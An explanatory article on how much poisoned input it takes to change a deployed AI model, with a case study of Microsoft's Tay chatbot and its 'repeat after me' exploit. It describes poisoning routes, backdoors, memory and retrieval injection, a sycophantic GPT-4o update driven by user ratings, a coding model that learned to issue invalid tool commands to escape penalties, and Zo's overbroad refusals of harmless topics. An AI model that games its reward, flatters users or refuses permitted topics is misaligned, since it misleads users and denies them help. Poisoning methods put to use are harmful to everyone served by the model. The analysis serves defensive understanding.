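# How much poisoned input it takes to change a deployed AI model, and what happened to Microsoft Tay

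## How input can change a model that is already in use

Data poisoning means supplying data that a machine learning system will learn from, in order to change how the system behaves later. It does not require breaking into anything. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways an outsider can do it. They can post corrupted material on the web for automated collectors to pick up, or send it directly to a system that gathers data from its users, such as a chatbot or a spam filter.

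The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and took down within a day. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of case studies, gives the usual account that a large number of deliberately malevolent tweets swamped the bot soon after its release. Accounts like this support a more general belief that changing a deployed AI system takes a large and sustained volume of hostile input. That belief could easily hold for some systems but not others, because a user's message can end up in several different places.

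### Weights and updates

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It combines an input with these weights to produce an output, such as a spam filter's verdict on an email or a language model's next stretch of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, divides a model's life into a training stage, which sets the weights, and a deployment stage, in which the model handles new input from its users.

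Deploying a model does not change its weights. Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, describes a chatbot's model as an enormous file of numbers that can stay the same for months or years. He quotes Jason Clinton, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same Claude 3 model file, which never changes.

Training moves the weights in small steps. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, write one step, for a simple classifier that learns from one example at a time, as

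*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η*ₜ (∇*ℓ*(*w*ₜ, (*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ)) + ∇*Ω*(*w*ₜ))

Here *w*ₜ is the current weights, *x*ₜ is the example and *y*ₜ is its label, the answer the model should have given. The loss *ℓ* measures how wrong the model was on that example, and its gradient ∇*ℓ* gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it makes the model less wrong. *Ω* is a penalty that keeps the weights from growing too large. The learning rate *η*ₜ sets the size of the step and usually shrinks over time.

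In a simple example, a spam filter has a single weight, for the word "invoice", and a positive weight means spam. The weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the loss is the standard logistic one with no regularization penalty. One email that contains the word and is labeled "legitimate" moves the weight to −0.05, and a second identical email moves it to about −0.099. Each repetition moves the weight slightly less because there is less error left to correct. The update doesn't depend on who sent the email or why. Large models usually average the gradient over a batch of examples for each update, so the gradient from one odd example in a batch of a thousand is divided by a thousand.

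### The routes in

Outside input can alter a system's behaviour after release by six routes. Only the last three touch the weights.

| Route | What changes | Who sees the effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The text in front of the model | The person in that conversation | Until the conversation ends |
| Assistant memory | Saved notes about one user | That user, in later conversations | Until someone deletes the note |
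| Retrieval | Documents that the system fetches before it answers | Anyone whose question brings up the document | As long as the document stays available |
| User ratings | The weights, at the next update | Everyone who uses the new version | Until a later update or a rollback undoes it |
| Periodic retraining | The weights, at the next update | Everyone who uses the new version | Until a later update or a rollback undoes it |
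| Online learning | The weights, item by item | Everyone, almost at once | Until newer data outweigh it, or the operator restores an old copy |

Suppose a user types "plumbers are crooks" five hundred times to a chatbot with fixed weights and no memory feature. The chatbot may well start calling plumbers crooks too, because all five hundred lines are part of the text it is continuing. The user then closes the chat. When the next person asks how to find a plumber, the model receives only that question and any standing instructions from the operator, and its weights have not changed. The probability of each possible reply is therefore the same as if the first conversation had never happened. Five million repetitions would make no difference, because they would only add more text to that first conversation. Willison has heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT in the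 hope of training a better bot, and he tells them it was a waste of time.

However, Willison adds that many providers' terms allow them to use conversations to improve their models, and outsiders cannot see how much of that text goes into the next version. If a provider trains on the plumber conversation, it belongs in the fifth row of the table instead of the first.

Memory lets an assistant carry information from one conversation to the next without any training. During a conversation the assistant saves a short note, such as a name or a preference, and the software adds it to the text of later conversations, so a false or malicious note keeps reappearing. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of five memory systems, found that poisoned entries affected all five, including entries that testers inserted after earlier sessions had filled the memory. But in four of the systems, only about a quarter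 of the retrievals of a poisoned note changed what the assistant did, and in the fifth the fraction was lower.

Retrieval works in a similar way, except that the text comes from a company's files or the web and can reach many people. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) describes an attack that plants documents where a retrieval system will find them. It distinguishes this from poisoning because the attack happens while the model is serving users and leaves the weights unchanged. The paper also describes such attacks as easier to carry out and harder to trace.

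These first three routes are forms of prompt injection, in which text changes a model's behaviour while the model is processing it but does not change the model itself. Removing the text therefore ends the attack. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a web page can work as a command. They call the attack indirect when the text comes from an outside source rather than from the user. Data poisoning works through a training update, and its effect stays in the weights even if the poisoned item is deleted afterwards.

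User ratings are the least noticeable way for input to change a model's weights. Preference tuning trains a language model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025, began withdrawing it on 28 April, and finished about a day later.

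Nobody attacked the system in that case. According to OpenAI's early assessment, ordinary users' ratings, combined with several other changes, seem to have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The episode is fair evidence that ratings can help to shift a model for everyone, but it doesn't show how many ratings that takes. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes a deliberate version, in which attackers coax biased answers out of a model and then reward them with a thumbs-up, but presents it as a possibility rather than an experimental result.

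Periodic retraining means updating a deployed model at intervals on data collected since the last update. Ratings are normally used to update the model on such a schedule too, but they are clicks rather than text written by a conversation partner or web author. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) studied written input. In their set-up, a malicious agent converses with a deployed chatbot, the operator adds the conversations to its training data, and the retrained chatbot then gives toxic replies to harmless users.

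How much one person can contribute to an update varies enormously. Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, updates its models with data from a large number of interactions. It trains its Tab model, which handles more than 400 million requests a day, on the suggestions that users accept and reject. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that new versions of Composer, Cursor's coding model, come out as often as every five hours. Each cycle uses billions of tokens (word fragments) from user interactions, and the new version is tested before release. According to the paper, the training signal is noisy and progress requires large batches. This should make it hard for one person acting alone to sabotage the model.

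But their account also shows that a flaw in the rule that turns user behaviour into training signal can matter more than the number of users. The pipeline originally threw away examples in which the model had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Because invalid commands were never penalised, the model learned to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small language models attempt 30 new shopping and customer-service tasks a day for simulated users, and fine-tuned them every night on the attempts that an automatic judge had accepted. One version of the judge wrongly counted polite resignation ("thanks for trying") as approval, and three of the five models trained with it collapsed after the first night. The models were tiny by current standards (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) and each learned from a single simulated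 user, so the result does not carry over to a service with millions of customers. It does show that input does not have to be hostile or sustained to make a model collapse when the update is small and the filter is poor.

Online learning updates a model continually, as each new item or small batch arrives, so the order of the items matters. Wang and Chaudhuri let an attacker alter a limited number of examples in a stream and found that attacks designed around the stream's order did markedly more harm than attacks that ignored it. Models whose learning rate fell quickly were more vulnerable, presumably because the early examples change the weights a lot and the later, unaltered ones can barely change them back. The attacker knew the training method and the whole stream in advance, which no Twitter user does, so the results are best read as showing what a very well-informed attacker could do.

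### What the attacker wants

The amount of poison needed also depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants general damage tries to make the model worse at everything, for instance by getting a spam filter to block so much legitimate mail that people switch it off. Vassilev and colleagues note that the simple method, feeding the model mislabeled examples, may require a large percentage of poisoned data. It is also hard to hide, because the model's ordinary accuracy figures drop.

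An attacker may have the narrower goal of making the model misjudge one product, one person or one family of malicious software while otherwise performing as before. In the targeted attacks that *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) surveys, the model misjudges clean inputs, which the victim has no reason to suspect. Vassilev and colleagues say that several wrongly labelled examples can be enough if the attacker can choose the labels.

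A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a visual pattern. The attacker needs access to the training data to plant the behaviour, and later to the input to supply the trigger. Tests that do not contain the trigger will not reveal the backdoor.

Sometimes one attack produces more than one of these effects, at different times. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued to train language models on text containing false facts. At first, the models repeated the false facts and produced fluent arguments for them. With further training, typically after about a thousand steps, their language broke down into repetition, but they still gave the false answers. In that experiment, changing the models' answers on a chosen subject took less poison than damaging the models generally, and anyone who measured only fluency would have caught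 the problem late.

### Counting the poison

A "large" amount of poisoned input can mean a large count or a large share. The poisoned count is the number of items the attacker supplies. The poisoned share is that number as a fraction of all the items, poisoned and clean, used in an update. If the attacker supplies 250 items, the share is 2.5 per cent when the update uses 10,000 items and 0.0025 per cent when it uses 10 million.

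Whether a larger update is harder to poison depends on whether the attacker needs a certain share of the data or a fixed number of items. If an attack works only above a share of 2.5 per cent, the attacker needs 250,000 items for the larger update, and big systems are protected by their size. If a fixed number is enough, 250 items work against both updates, and collecting more clean data does not protect either one. Much of the older literature expresses the requirement as a share. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) gives 10 or 20 per cent of the training data as examples of the relatively large fraction needed for general damage or backdoors. Ten per cent of an update of 10 million items is a million, which is close to what people seem to mean by a flood.

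### The claim to be tested

The claim that changing a deployed model takes large and sustained hostile input combines three claims, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

The best evidence that an attack must be large would be experiments that vary the amount of poison and find no effect below a high count or a high share. A repeatable attack with a few dozen or a few hundred items would count against this, provided that the change shows up for people other than the attacker. To find out whether an attack must also be sustained, researchers would need to measure how long the changed behaviour lasts after the attacker stops. If ordinary data soon reverse the change, the attacker has to keep going. Wang and Chaudhuri's analysis suggests that the answer depends partly on the attacker's goal. A concentrated burst most affects the versions of the model that come right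 after it, while harm over a long period requires poison spread along the data stream.

Poisoned input need not look hostile. It can be as inoffensive as a thumbs-up on a slightly slanted answer. According to MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data*, it need not carry false labels either.

Experimenters often give the attacker knowledge or access that an outsider would lack, so a real attack may need more poisoned input than a laboratory result suggests. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. Reports of real incidents may instead overstate the amount needed. If thousands of people sent abuse to a chatbot, far fewer messages might have been enough to change it. Nobody can calculate the poisoned share of the data without knowing how much clean data there was, and the incident was data poisoning only if the chatbot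 was learning from those messages.

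## Microsoft Tay in March 2016

Microsoft released Tay on Wednesday 23 March 2016. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the company's research arm and its Bing search unit had built the bot to imitate how 18- to 24-year-olds write on social media. People could talk to it on Twitter and on two messaging apps, Kik and GroupMe. On the bot's website, quoted by Snopes (2016), Microsoft said that Tay was for research on "conversational understanding" and that it chose this age group because of its heavy use of mobile chat services. According to Business Insider's *Microsoft just launched an artificial intelligence bot for teens*, Tay could tell jokes and stories, play "would you rather" and rate pictures that users sent.

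The website listed anonymised public data as the bot's main source. OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot* quotes its statement that the developers had "modeled, cleaned and filtered" this data. Staff including improvisational comedians wrote additional material, so people had scripted at least some of what Tay posted. Vanian noted that Microsoft did not name the AI techniques it had used.

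Microsoft's slogan for the bot was "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and the sentence on its website went on to promise an experience "more personalized for you". According to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*, Tay recorded a user's nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status if the user volunteered them. The bot could use these details to make a simple profile that the user could delete, and Microsoft might keep anonymised conversations for up to a year. One of Tay's developers told BuzzFeed that the bot got smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you" (quoted in Walker, 2016). This sounds more like assistant memory than online learning, although many later accounts take the slogan to mean that every conversation retrained the model. Microsoft's description left open whether one person's messages could also change the replies that everyone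 else received.

### XiaoIce

Microsoft had some reason to expect a quiet launch. A similar Microsoft chatbot, XiaoIce, had been running on Chinese social media since late 2014. Silicon UK reports that it had held more than 40 million conversations without incident and had appeared as a television weather presenter. Santa Clara University's comparison of the two bots quotes a New York Times report that people often turned to XiaoIce when they were heartbroken or had lost a job.

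The size of XiaoIce's audience is unclear because sources use the figure of 40 million for different things. Silicon UK reports it as the number of conversations, and Microsoft as the number of people using the bot. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports it as the number of followers on the social network Weibo, 15 million of whom chatted with the bot.

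Vanian attributes XiaoIce's clean record largely to censorship. The bot took in language from a heavily regulated web, and the authorities would probably have stopped anyone who tried to feed it abuse. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reports that Microsoft had also released a similar bot in Japan without this kind of trouble. Censorship is a less obvious explanation there. XiaoIce shows that a chatbot can talk to millions of people for more than a year without becoming notorious for abuse, but it is poor evidence of how much hostile input such a bot can withstand, because nobody reported how much it received.

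### Sixteen hours online

Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*, from an online encyclopedia of internet culture, puts Tay's first tweet at 8:14 am. At around 2 pm Eastern time, someone posted about the bot on /pol/, 4chan's anonymous politics board. If both times are Eastern, Tay had been running for about six hours. The thread drew 315 replies, and users posted more than 15 screenshots of exchanges they had provoked on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) describes the 4chan post as a call to inundate the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. BuzzFeed News describes a less organized effort, in which people noticed that the bot would say almost anything and joined in, while word also spread on 4chan and a similar forum, 8chan.

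In its offensive posts, Tay denied the Holocaust, praised Hitler, called for genocide, abused women and endorsed a conspiracy theory about the attacks of 11 September 2001. One user got it to insult Zoë Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of online harassment. Others got it to post something offensive about a photograph of Hitler by using a game in which the bot circled a face in a picture and added a caption. In many of the worst posts, Tay was repeating what a user had just told it to say, but in some it was not, and people still disagree about how much it had learned.

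Tay did not move steadily from friendly to hateful. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found that within 15 hours the bot had both called feminism a cult and professed to love it. It also gave contradictory answers about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, and nobody had told it to repeat either answer. Snopes cites a cheerful compliment on a user's picture as an example of Tay's early good behaviour, but that tweet is dated 24 March, so it probably comes from the last hours of the run, when the bot was already notorious.

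Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity, and the same article shows it declining to comment when a user first tried to draw out an antisemitic remark. Microsoft also began deleting Tay's offensive tweets, but accounts differ on when it started. According to Know Your Meme, the company deleted tweets and altered the bot's ability to learn throughout the day. The Verge reported that the clean-up started on the morning of 24 March, by which time the bot had stopped posting. One tweet disappeared that morning while a reporter was writing The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016).

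The Washington Post also suspected that Microsoft's staff had begun to correct Tay's replies before the shutdown. Some users had repeatedly tried to get Tay to support Gamergate, an online campaign that harassed women in the video game industry, and at one point it appeared to agree. Later it answered questions about Gamergate with a couple of almost identical messages condemning it. This looks like an intervention by staff, but a differently worded question could also have triggered a reply that Tay's writers had prepared before launch. Tay had stock answers on some other sensitive subjects, including the New York police killing of Eric Garner in 2014.

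Just past midnight, Tay tweeted that it needed sleep after so many conversations, and Microsoft took it offline. It had been online for 16 hours, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*. The Verge counted more than 96,000 tweets, an average of 100 a minute. According to Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016), no human made the final decision about what the bot posted, and checking every tweet at that speed would have required a large staff.

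Accounts of the attack often cite the figure of 96,000. This is the number of posts Tay sent to all users, friendly and hostile, so it does not measure the size of the attack. IEEE Spectrum calls the proportion of abusive posts "troubling" but gives no number.

### Microsoft's explanations

Microsoft explained the failure three times in two days, and the explanations differ. On 24 March, it first said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", and that these responses reflected the kinds of interaction some people were having with the bot. In the fuller statement that TechRadar published, Microsoft blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". The first explanation attributes the failure to what the bot learned, while the second would also fit a bot that had learned nothing and only did what users asked.

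Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, gave the third explanation on 25 March in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company was "deeply sorry" for the tweets, and that they did not represent Microsoft or how it had designed Tay. He explained that XiaoIce's success had made the company wonder whether such a bot would be as captivating in a very different culture. He wrote that Microsoft had stress-tested Tay under various conditions and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". As a result, he said, Tay had tweeted reprehensible words and images. Lee accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing this.

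Lee said very little about the attack itself. He attributed it to "a subset of people" who had coordinated and exploited a vulnerability in Tay. BBC's *Tay* notes that he did not explain the vulnerability, and The Washington Post and Vanian likewise complain that he did not explain the oversight. The vulnerability could have been a command that should not have existed, a gap in the filters, or a rule that let new messages into the model without checks. Only the last of these would make Tay a case of data poisoning.

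"Coordinated" is just as vague. It could mean that organisers assigned tasks or that strangers copied a trick from a screenshot. The 4chan thread is good evidence that people encouraged one another and compared results. It doesn't show that the attack required many people, and Lee did not attribute the failure to the volume of hostile messages. His phrase "this specific attack" suggests that Microsoft had found a particular weakness, which a few people might have been able to exploit.

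Lee also wrote that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", so the difficulties are social as well as technical. He added that Microsoft could not predict every possible misuse without learning from mistakes, and that it would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent.

### The accidental return

Tay started tweeting again five days later, on 30 March, and Fortune (2016) reported a post about smoking drugs in front of the police. The bot then got stuck in a loop, tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" at itself and several other accounts several times a second. These tweets filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Know Your Meme reports 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, or 280 a minute, nearly three times the average rate on the first day.

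One technology blog speculated that someone had hacked the account. Fortune reported that Microsoft told CNBC it had put Tay online by mistake during testing. The company made the account private.

The second failure could have happened without an attacker. The repeated message looks like a standard warning to users who write too quickly, and the bot's own tweets may have kept triggering it. The drug post isn't evidence of poisoning either, because Tay was already joking about its fondness for marijuana in Vanian's launch-day article.

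Tay's return does not show whether the racist behaviour would have persisted after a week without hostile input. Fortune noted that Tay was not posting racism or misogyny this time, but Microsoft had spent that week adjusting the bot, and the second run was very short. The difference could be due to the adjustments or to the absence of users asking for abuse, or the hostile input may never have changed the model.

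### Zo

Tay never returned to public use. In December 2016 Microsoft released another English-language chatbot, Zo. At first it was available only by invitation and only on Kik, where strangers could not watch its conversations as they had watched Tay's on Twitter. IEEE Spectrum reports that Microsoft designed Zo to shut down discussion of contentious subjects, including politics and religion. If a user kept pressing, Zo left the conversation with a line such as "im better than u bye".

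Critics thought this went too far. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*, a public record that collects 28 reports about Tay, includes a Wired UK article calling Zo a censored version of Tay. It also lists a 2018 Quartz article whose headline called the "politically correct" chatbot even worse than the racist one. Quartz objected that Zo would talk about Christianity but refused to discuss any mention of the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, even a favourable one. Such a filter reacts to words regardless of what the user means, so it turns away harmless users along with trolls.

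The restrictions also failed at times. In 2017, during a conversation about healthcare, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Qur'an was violent. Later the same month, it described Windows, Microsoft's own operating system, as spyware. Neither incident involved a crowd of hostile users. Microsoft withdrew Zo from one platform after another in 2019.

### Figures that Microsoft never published

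Microsoft has not published how many people attacked Tay, how many messages they sent, or what share of all incoming messages came from them. The 315 replies on 4chan cannot substitute for any of these figures, because one person can reply many times, a reply in the thread is not a message to the bot, and many people who baited Tay may never have seen the thread.

Tay posted 96,000 tweets, mostly in reply to people, so it answered very roughly 96,000 public messages. This estimate leaves out private messages and the conversations on Kik and GroupMe. The published record is compatible with 300 of those public messages being hostile, or about 0.3 per cent, and also with 30,000, or about 31 per cent.

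Microsoft has also never explained whether or how it updated the model during those 16 hours. Wired cited an outsider, Dennis Mortensen, who ran a company that made an automated scheduling assistant. He thought it likely that the system continuously took in new data, including its own conversations with users, an inference based partly on Microsoft's earlier work on XiaoIce. Wired considered it nearly impossible to determine exactly what had gone wrong.

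The timing is better documented. About ten hours passed between the 4chan post and the shutdown, so if hostile users did change the model, they did it in less than a day.

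## What caused Tay's posts

Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, blamed Tay's posts on a vulnerability but did not say what it was, so outsiders have had to infer it from the posts. CNN (2016) identified it as the "repeat after me" command, which made Tay post whatever a user said. Others say that abusive messages retrained Tay, which then offended people who had not provoked it. A less well-known view is that Tay had learned its worst lines from old tweets before its release.

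How much hostile input the attack needed depends on what caused the posts. If users dictated them, each post took one or two messages. If the offensive lines were already in the training data, users only had to ask the right question. Tay was a case of data poisoning only if users retrained it, and only then could the incident show how much poisoned input it takes to change a deployed model.

The people who have publicly argued about the cause had no access to Tay's code, logs or training data. They worked from its tweets, some of which Microsoft was deleting, and from screenshots users chose to share.

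### The "repeat after me" command

Davi Ottenheimer described the trick in *Repeat After Me* (2016), on his security blog, flyingpenguin. A user sent the command, Tay answered that it would do its best, the user sent something offensive, and Tay posted the same words. The user then took a screenshot of only Tay's post, which hid that the words were the user's own. Ottenheimer compared the command to a shop's card terminal that still accepts test cards, which somebody will eventually discover.

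He writes that he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that the cause was "almost always dictation". But he published no count, and he describes the examples he posted as a small, non-random sample, so nobody can check the proportion. In the same post he makes the stronger claim that any objectionable statement started with the command. He cites The Verge in support, which had searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had written. However, his quotation stops just before the next sentence, where The Verge reported that some of the bot's weirder remarks had come out unprompted.

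Ottenheimer calls the command a backdoor, by which he means an unguarded way into the software, not one that an attacker plants through training data.

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, published a timeline on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He puts the first thread about Tay on 4chan's /pol/ board at 11:00 on 23 March. He writes that the board's users spent the afternoon trolling the bot more or less at random, with no sign that they knew how it worked, and in his judgement they did not poison it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the command, and at 16:55 someone posted instructions on /pol/ with a working example.

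These times are probably Pacific, because 11:00 Pacific is 2 pm Eastern, the time Know Your Meme gives for the 4chan post. If so, the trolling had gone on for nearly six hours when the first user found the command, and Tay had about four and a half hours left.

The timeline counts against the idea that ordinary abuse gradually turned Tay hostile. If conversation had been retraining the bot, its replies to everyone should have worsened over the afternoon. In Thomas's account, the worst posts followed a single discovery. Hourly counts of offensive posts would have been a better test, but Thomas was reading threads. The timeline also does not rule out that Tay learned from the dictated text once users began dictating.

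The command fits well with Microsoft's references to Tay's "commenting skills" and a "specific attack", and it also makes sense of the word "coordinated". Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, doubted there was a central plot and thought outsiders often mistake spontaneous behaviour for a conspiracy. One set of instructions on a busy forum would be enough to get hundreds of strangers to do the same thing.

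### Where the command came from

If a programmer wrote the command as a rule, it was an ordinary software fault. Thomas thought this was the most likely explanation, because a blunt order is unlike the chatty exchanges the bot was built to handle. He guessed that developers had used the command for testing and nobody had removed it before launch.

In a second post, Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he traced the rule to ALICE, an older chatbot that worked from hand-written rules. He found a public file of ALICE rules, descended from a 2001 version, with entries for "repeat after me" and "repeat this". When he tried the standard version of ALICE online, it repeated text that he typed after "repeat this", but it returned only three dots for "repeat after me", the command that had worked on Tay. In the file, the entry for "repeat after me" led to a refusal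 to play word games. The resemblance to Tay's rule is loose, and any programmer could write a repeat command in a few minutes without borrowing it.

Thomas called his work an inference and said that he had seen none of Tay's code and might be wrong, but Ottenheimer cites it as "scientific proof".

An anonymous commenter on Thomas's first post claimed to have worked on Tay at Microsoft Research in its early stages. The commenter said that Tay was a search engine and had nothing to do with AI, so blaming the bot made as little sense as blaming Google when pranksters manipulate its results. Nobody has verified the claim, but it resembles the description in a peer-reviewed study. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes XiaoIce and Tay as able to store conversations, search them for a similar situation and rank the possible answers. Its account of XiaoIce is based largely on an article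 by the head of XiaoIce's development team, who claimed that the bot's known scenarios covered 51 per cent of common human conversations.

### The case that users retrained Tay

The most influential version of the retraining theory appears in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* reproduces the entry. According to the entry, Tay used its Twitter conversations as training data, and hostile users coordinated to exploit this feedback loop. They used "repeat after me" to skew the dataset towards racist and offensive language. Tay then began to generate such language itself and repeated it, unprompted, to innocent users.

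That last step is what would make Tay a poisoning case, because the attackers would have changed the bot for other people. The entry's history gives little reason to trust it. ATLAS grew out of a catalogue called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft announced jointly with MITRE in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). The matrix's early entry on Tay, preserved on Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, does not mention the command. It attributes the posts to poisoned training data and cites only Lee's apology, which never explained the mechanism, and a 2019 magazine article.

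The matrix's entry on Tay seems to rely on what was already public, so Microsoft's part in the matrix probably doesn't amount to an admission that users had retrained Tay. The same page lists Microsoft as the reporter of two tests that its own security staff ran on its products, but it lists no reporter for the Tay entry.

Many later accounts repeat the theory. *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, a chapter in an O'Reilly security book, describes Tay as having internalised abuse and reproduced it without provocation, and calls the episode both prompt injection and data poisoning. The podcast Malicious Life says Tay "absorbed everything it repeated", but gives no example of a dictated phrase that came back later. In July 2026 the Israeli security think tank INSS (2026) still listed Tay first among its prominent real-world cases of data poisoning. The agreement between these accounts adds little support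 for the theory unless some of them had evidence of their own.

Thomas at first believed much the same thing. He originally wrote in his post that dictated text entered Tay's language system, where the bot could remix it in later conversations, and that this was why the episode counted as poisoning. He then searched Tay's later tweets for dictated text, found no evidence that the bot had reused it, and added a note that he now thought the paragraph was wrong. As far as he could tell, Tay repeated the text only in direct response to the command, and users spread it by retweeting it or posting screenshots.

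His search directly tested the theory in the ATLAS entry. If Tay had learned from dictated text, some of that text should have appeared in replies to people who had not asked for it. He did not describe how he searched, and one person could easily have missed examples in a large and partly deleted set of tweets. Still, one well-documented example would have shown that Tay was reusing dictated text, and none of the accounts making that claim includes one.

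The best evidence for retraining comes from Microsoft's descriptions of the product. *Tay: Crowdsourcing a PR Nightmare*, an essay on a Harvard University website, quotes the company as expecting "the AI to get better and better" with more interaction. The essay concludes that Tay's training data "likely" included users' tweets. Walker draws a similar conclusion from the developer's remark to BuzzFeed, although the remark was about how Tay spoke to the same user. Neither statement gives a timescale. Microsoft could have meant that it would collect conversations and train a later version on them. A spokeswoman whom Ottenheimer quotes seems to have meant something like this when she said that whatever Tay learned would "inform future products".

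Neff and Nagy analysed 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and found that some people saw the bot as a victim of human nastiness while others saw it as a warning about dangerous technology. They write at several points as if Tay learned from Twitter, but they state that their goal is not to explain how or why it became antisocial, so their study does not settle what caused its posts.

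If their description of stored conversations is correct, though, a user might have changed Tay's replies without any retraining. Suppose the bot added each new exchange to the collection it searched. One message containing an offensive answer to a common question could then have been enough for Tay to repeat that answer to anyone who asked something similar. No published evidence shows that Tay's collection grew during those 16 hours.

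### Training data that was already offensive

Within days of the shutdown, the machine learning researcher Stephen Merity argued in *TayAndYou* that, contrary to press accounts, the bot was toxic before it had any contact with the public. He found that one reply that had seemed witty duplicated a tweet from a month earlier. He expected that most of the replies that attracted attention, whether clever or offensive, would also be near-exact copies of older text. He thought it "entirely possible" that Tay did no online learning.

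Anyone can test Merity's argument. If the wording of a reply appears in a tweet from before 23 March, Tay did not learn it from the users who attacked it that day. But his example is a witty reply, and he doesn't say how many of the offensive replies had earlier matches. He also admits he was speculating when he said Tay was probably a recurrent neural network, which reads the previous tweets and then produces a reply one word at a time. Such a network can memorise its training text, but a program that looks up stored replies would produce exact copies more easily, so his example fits Neff and Nagy's description at least as well as his own.

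Merity compared Tay with a conversational model from Google that had learned from film and television subtitles. Asked about the purpose of existence, the model answered that it was to find out what happens when we get to Earth. The model was, in effect, generating film dialogue, but reporters treated such answers as its opinions. Merity thought people were making the same mistake with Tay by treating scraps of old tweets as beliefs the bot had acquired.

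Microsoft had claimed to clean and filter its training data, which is some evidence against his explanation. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) points out that the company only ever described this data as "public data", so outsiders cannot judge how well the filter worked. Even a filter that caught every slur would miss a sentence that is offensive only as the answer to a particular question.

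Merity did not think the training data explained everything. He called the repeat command "a trivial attack vector" and noticed that Tay had only a few phrases for captioning faces. Tay's compliment on a photograph of Hitler therefore required no learning. A user sent one picture, and the bot added one of its stock captions.

Old offensive tweets in the training data would not make this a poisoning attack either, at least in the usual sense, because the people who wrote them did so before Tay existed and were not trying to influence it.

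### Replies that nobody dictated

When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up and added a clapping emoji. Tay answered in its own words, so dictation cannot explain the reply. Ottenheimer's "almost always" allows for a few such cases but does not explain them.

If users retrained Tay, someone must have supplied the denial earlier that day. None of these analysts gives the time of Tay's reply. If it came before 16:50 on Thomas's timeline, nobody had yet discovered the command that, according to ATLAS, skewed the data.

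A simpler explanation is that "It was made up" came from the training data. The phrase could answer a question about almost any rumour, so a bot that matched on the form of the question, "did this happen?", could have taken it from an old tweet about a celebrity's divorce. New America similarly says that Tay could recognise "Holocaust" as a noun and draw associations with it but had no knowledge of it as a historical event. It attributes those associations to both the training data and what the bot encountered afterwards, without separating the two.

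When a user asked Tay whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, the bot answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Guardian presented this as a sudden turn in a long and fairly dull conversation. Thomas recovered the exchange from Google's cache and accepted that no one had dictated the line. He thought it was a typical machine-made sentence. The program had, in his view, connected related words from a large body of text without understanding how they fit together. He suggested that if the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have replied that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity.

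Ottenheimer dismisses the example as a stretch because The Guardian could find only a couple of illogical exchanges among 100,000 tweets. But printing an example does not mean the newspaper counted the rest. The retraining theory could explain the reply, since users had been mentioning Hitler for hours and a bot that learned from them might have begun to connect him with unrelated subjects. However, people on Twitter were comparing things to Hitler long before Tay's release, so the reply could also have come from older tweets. Merity's method would help here too. If nobody can find the sentence in an older tweet, Tay probably composed it rather than copying it.

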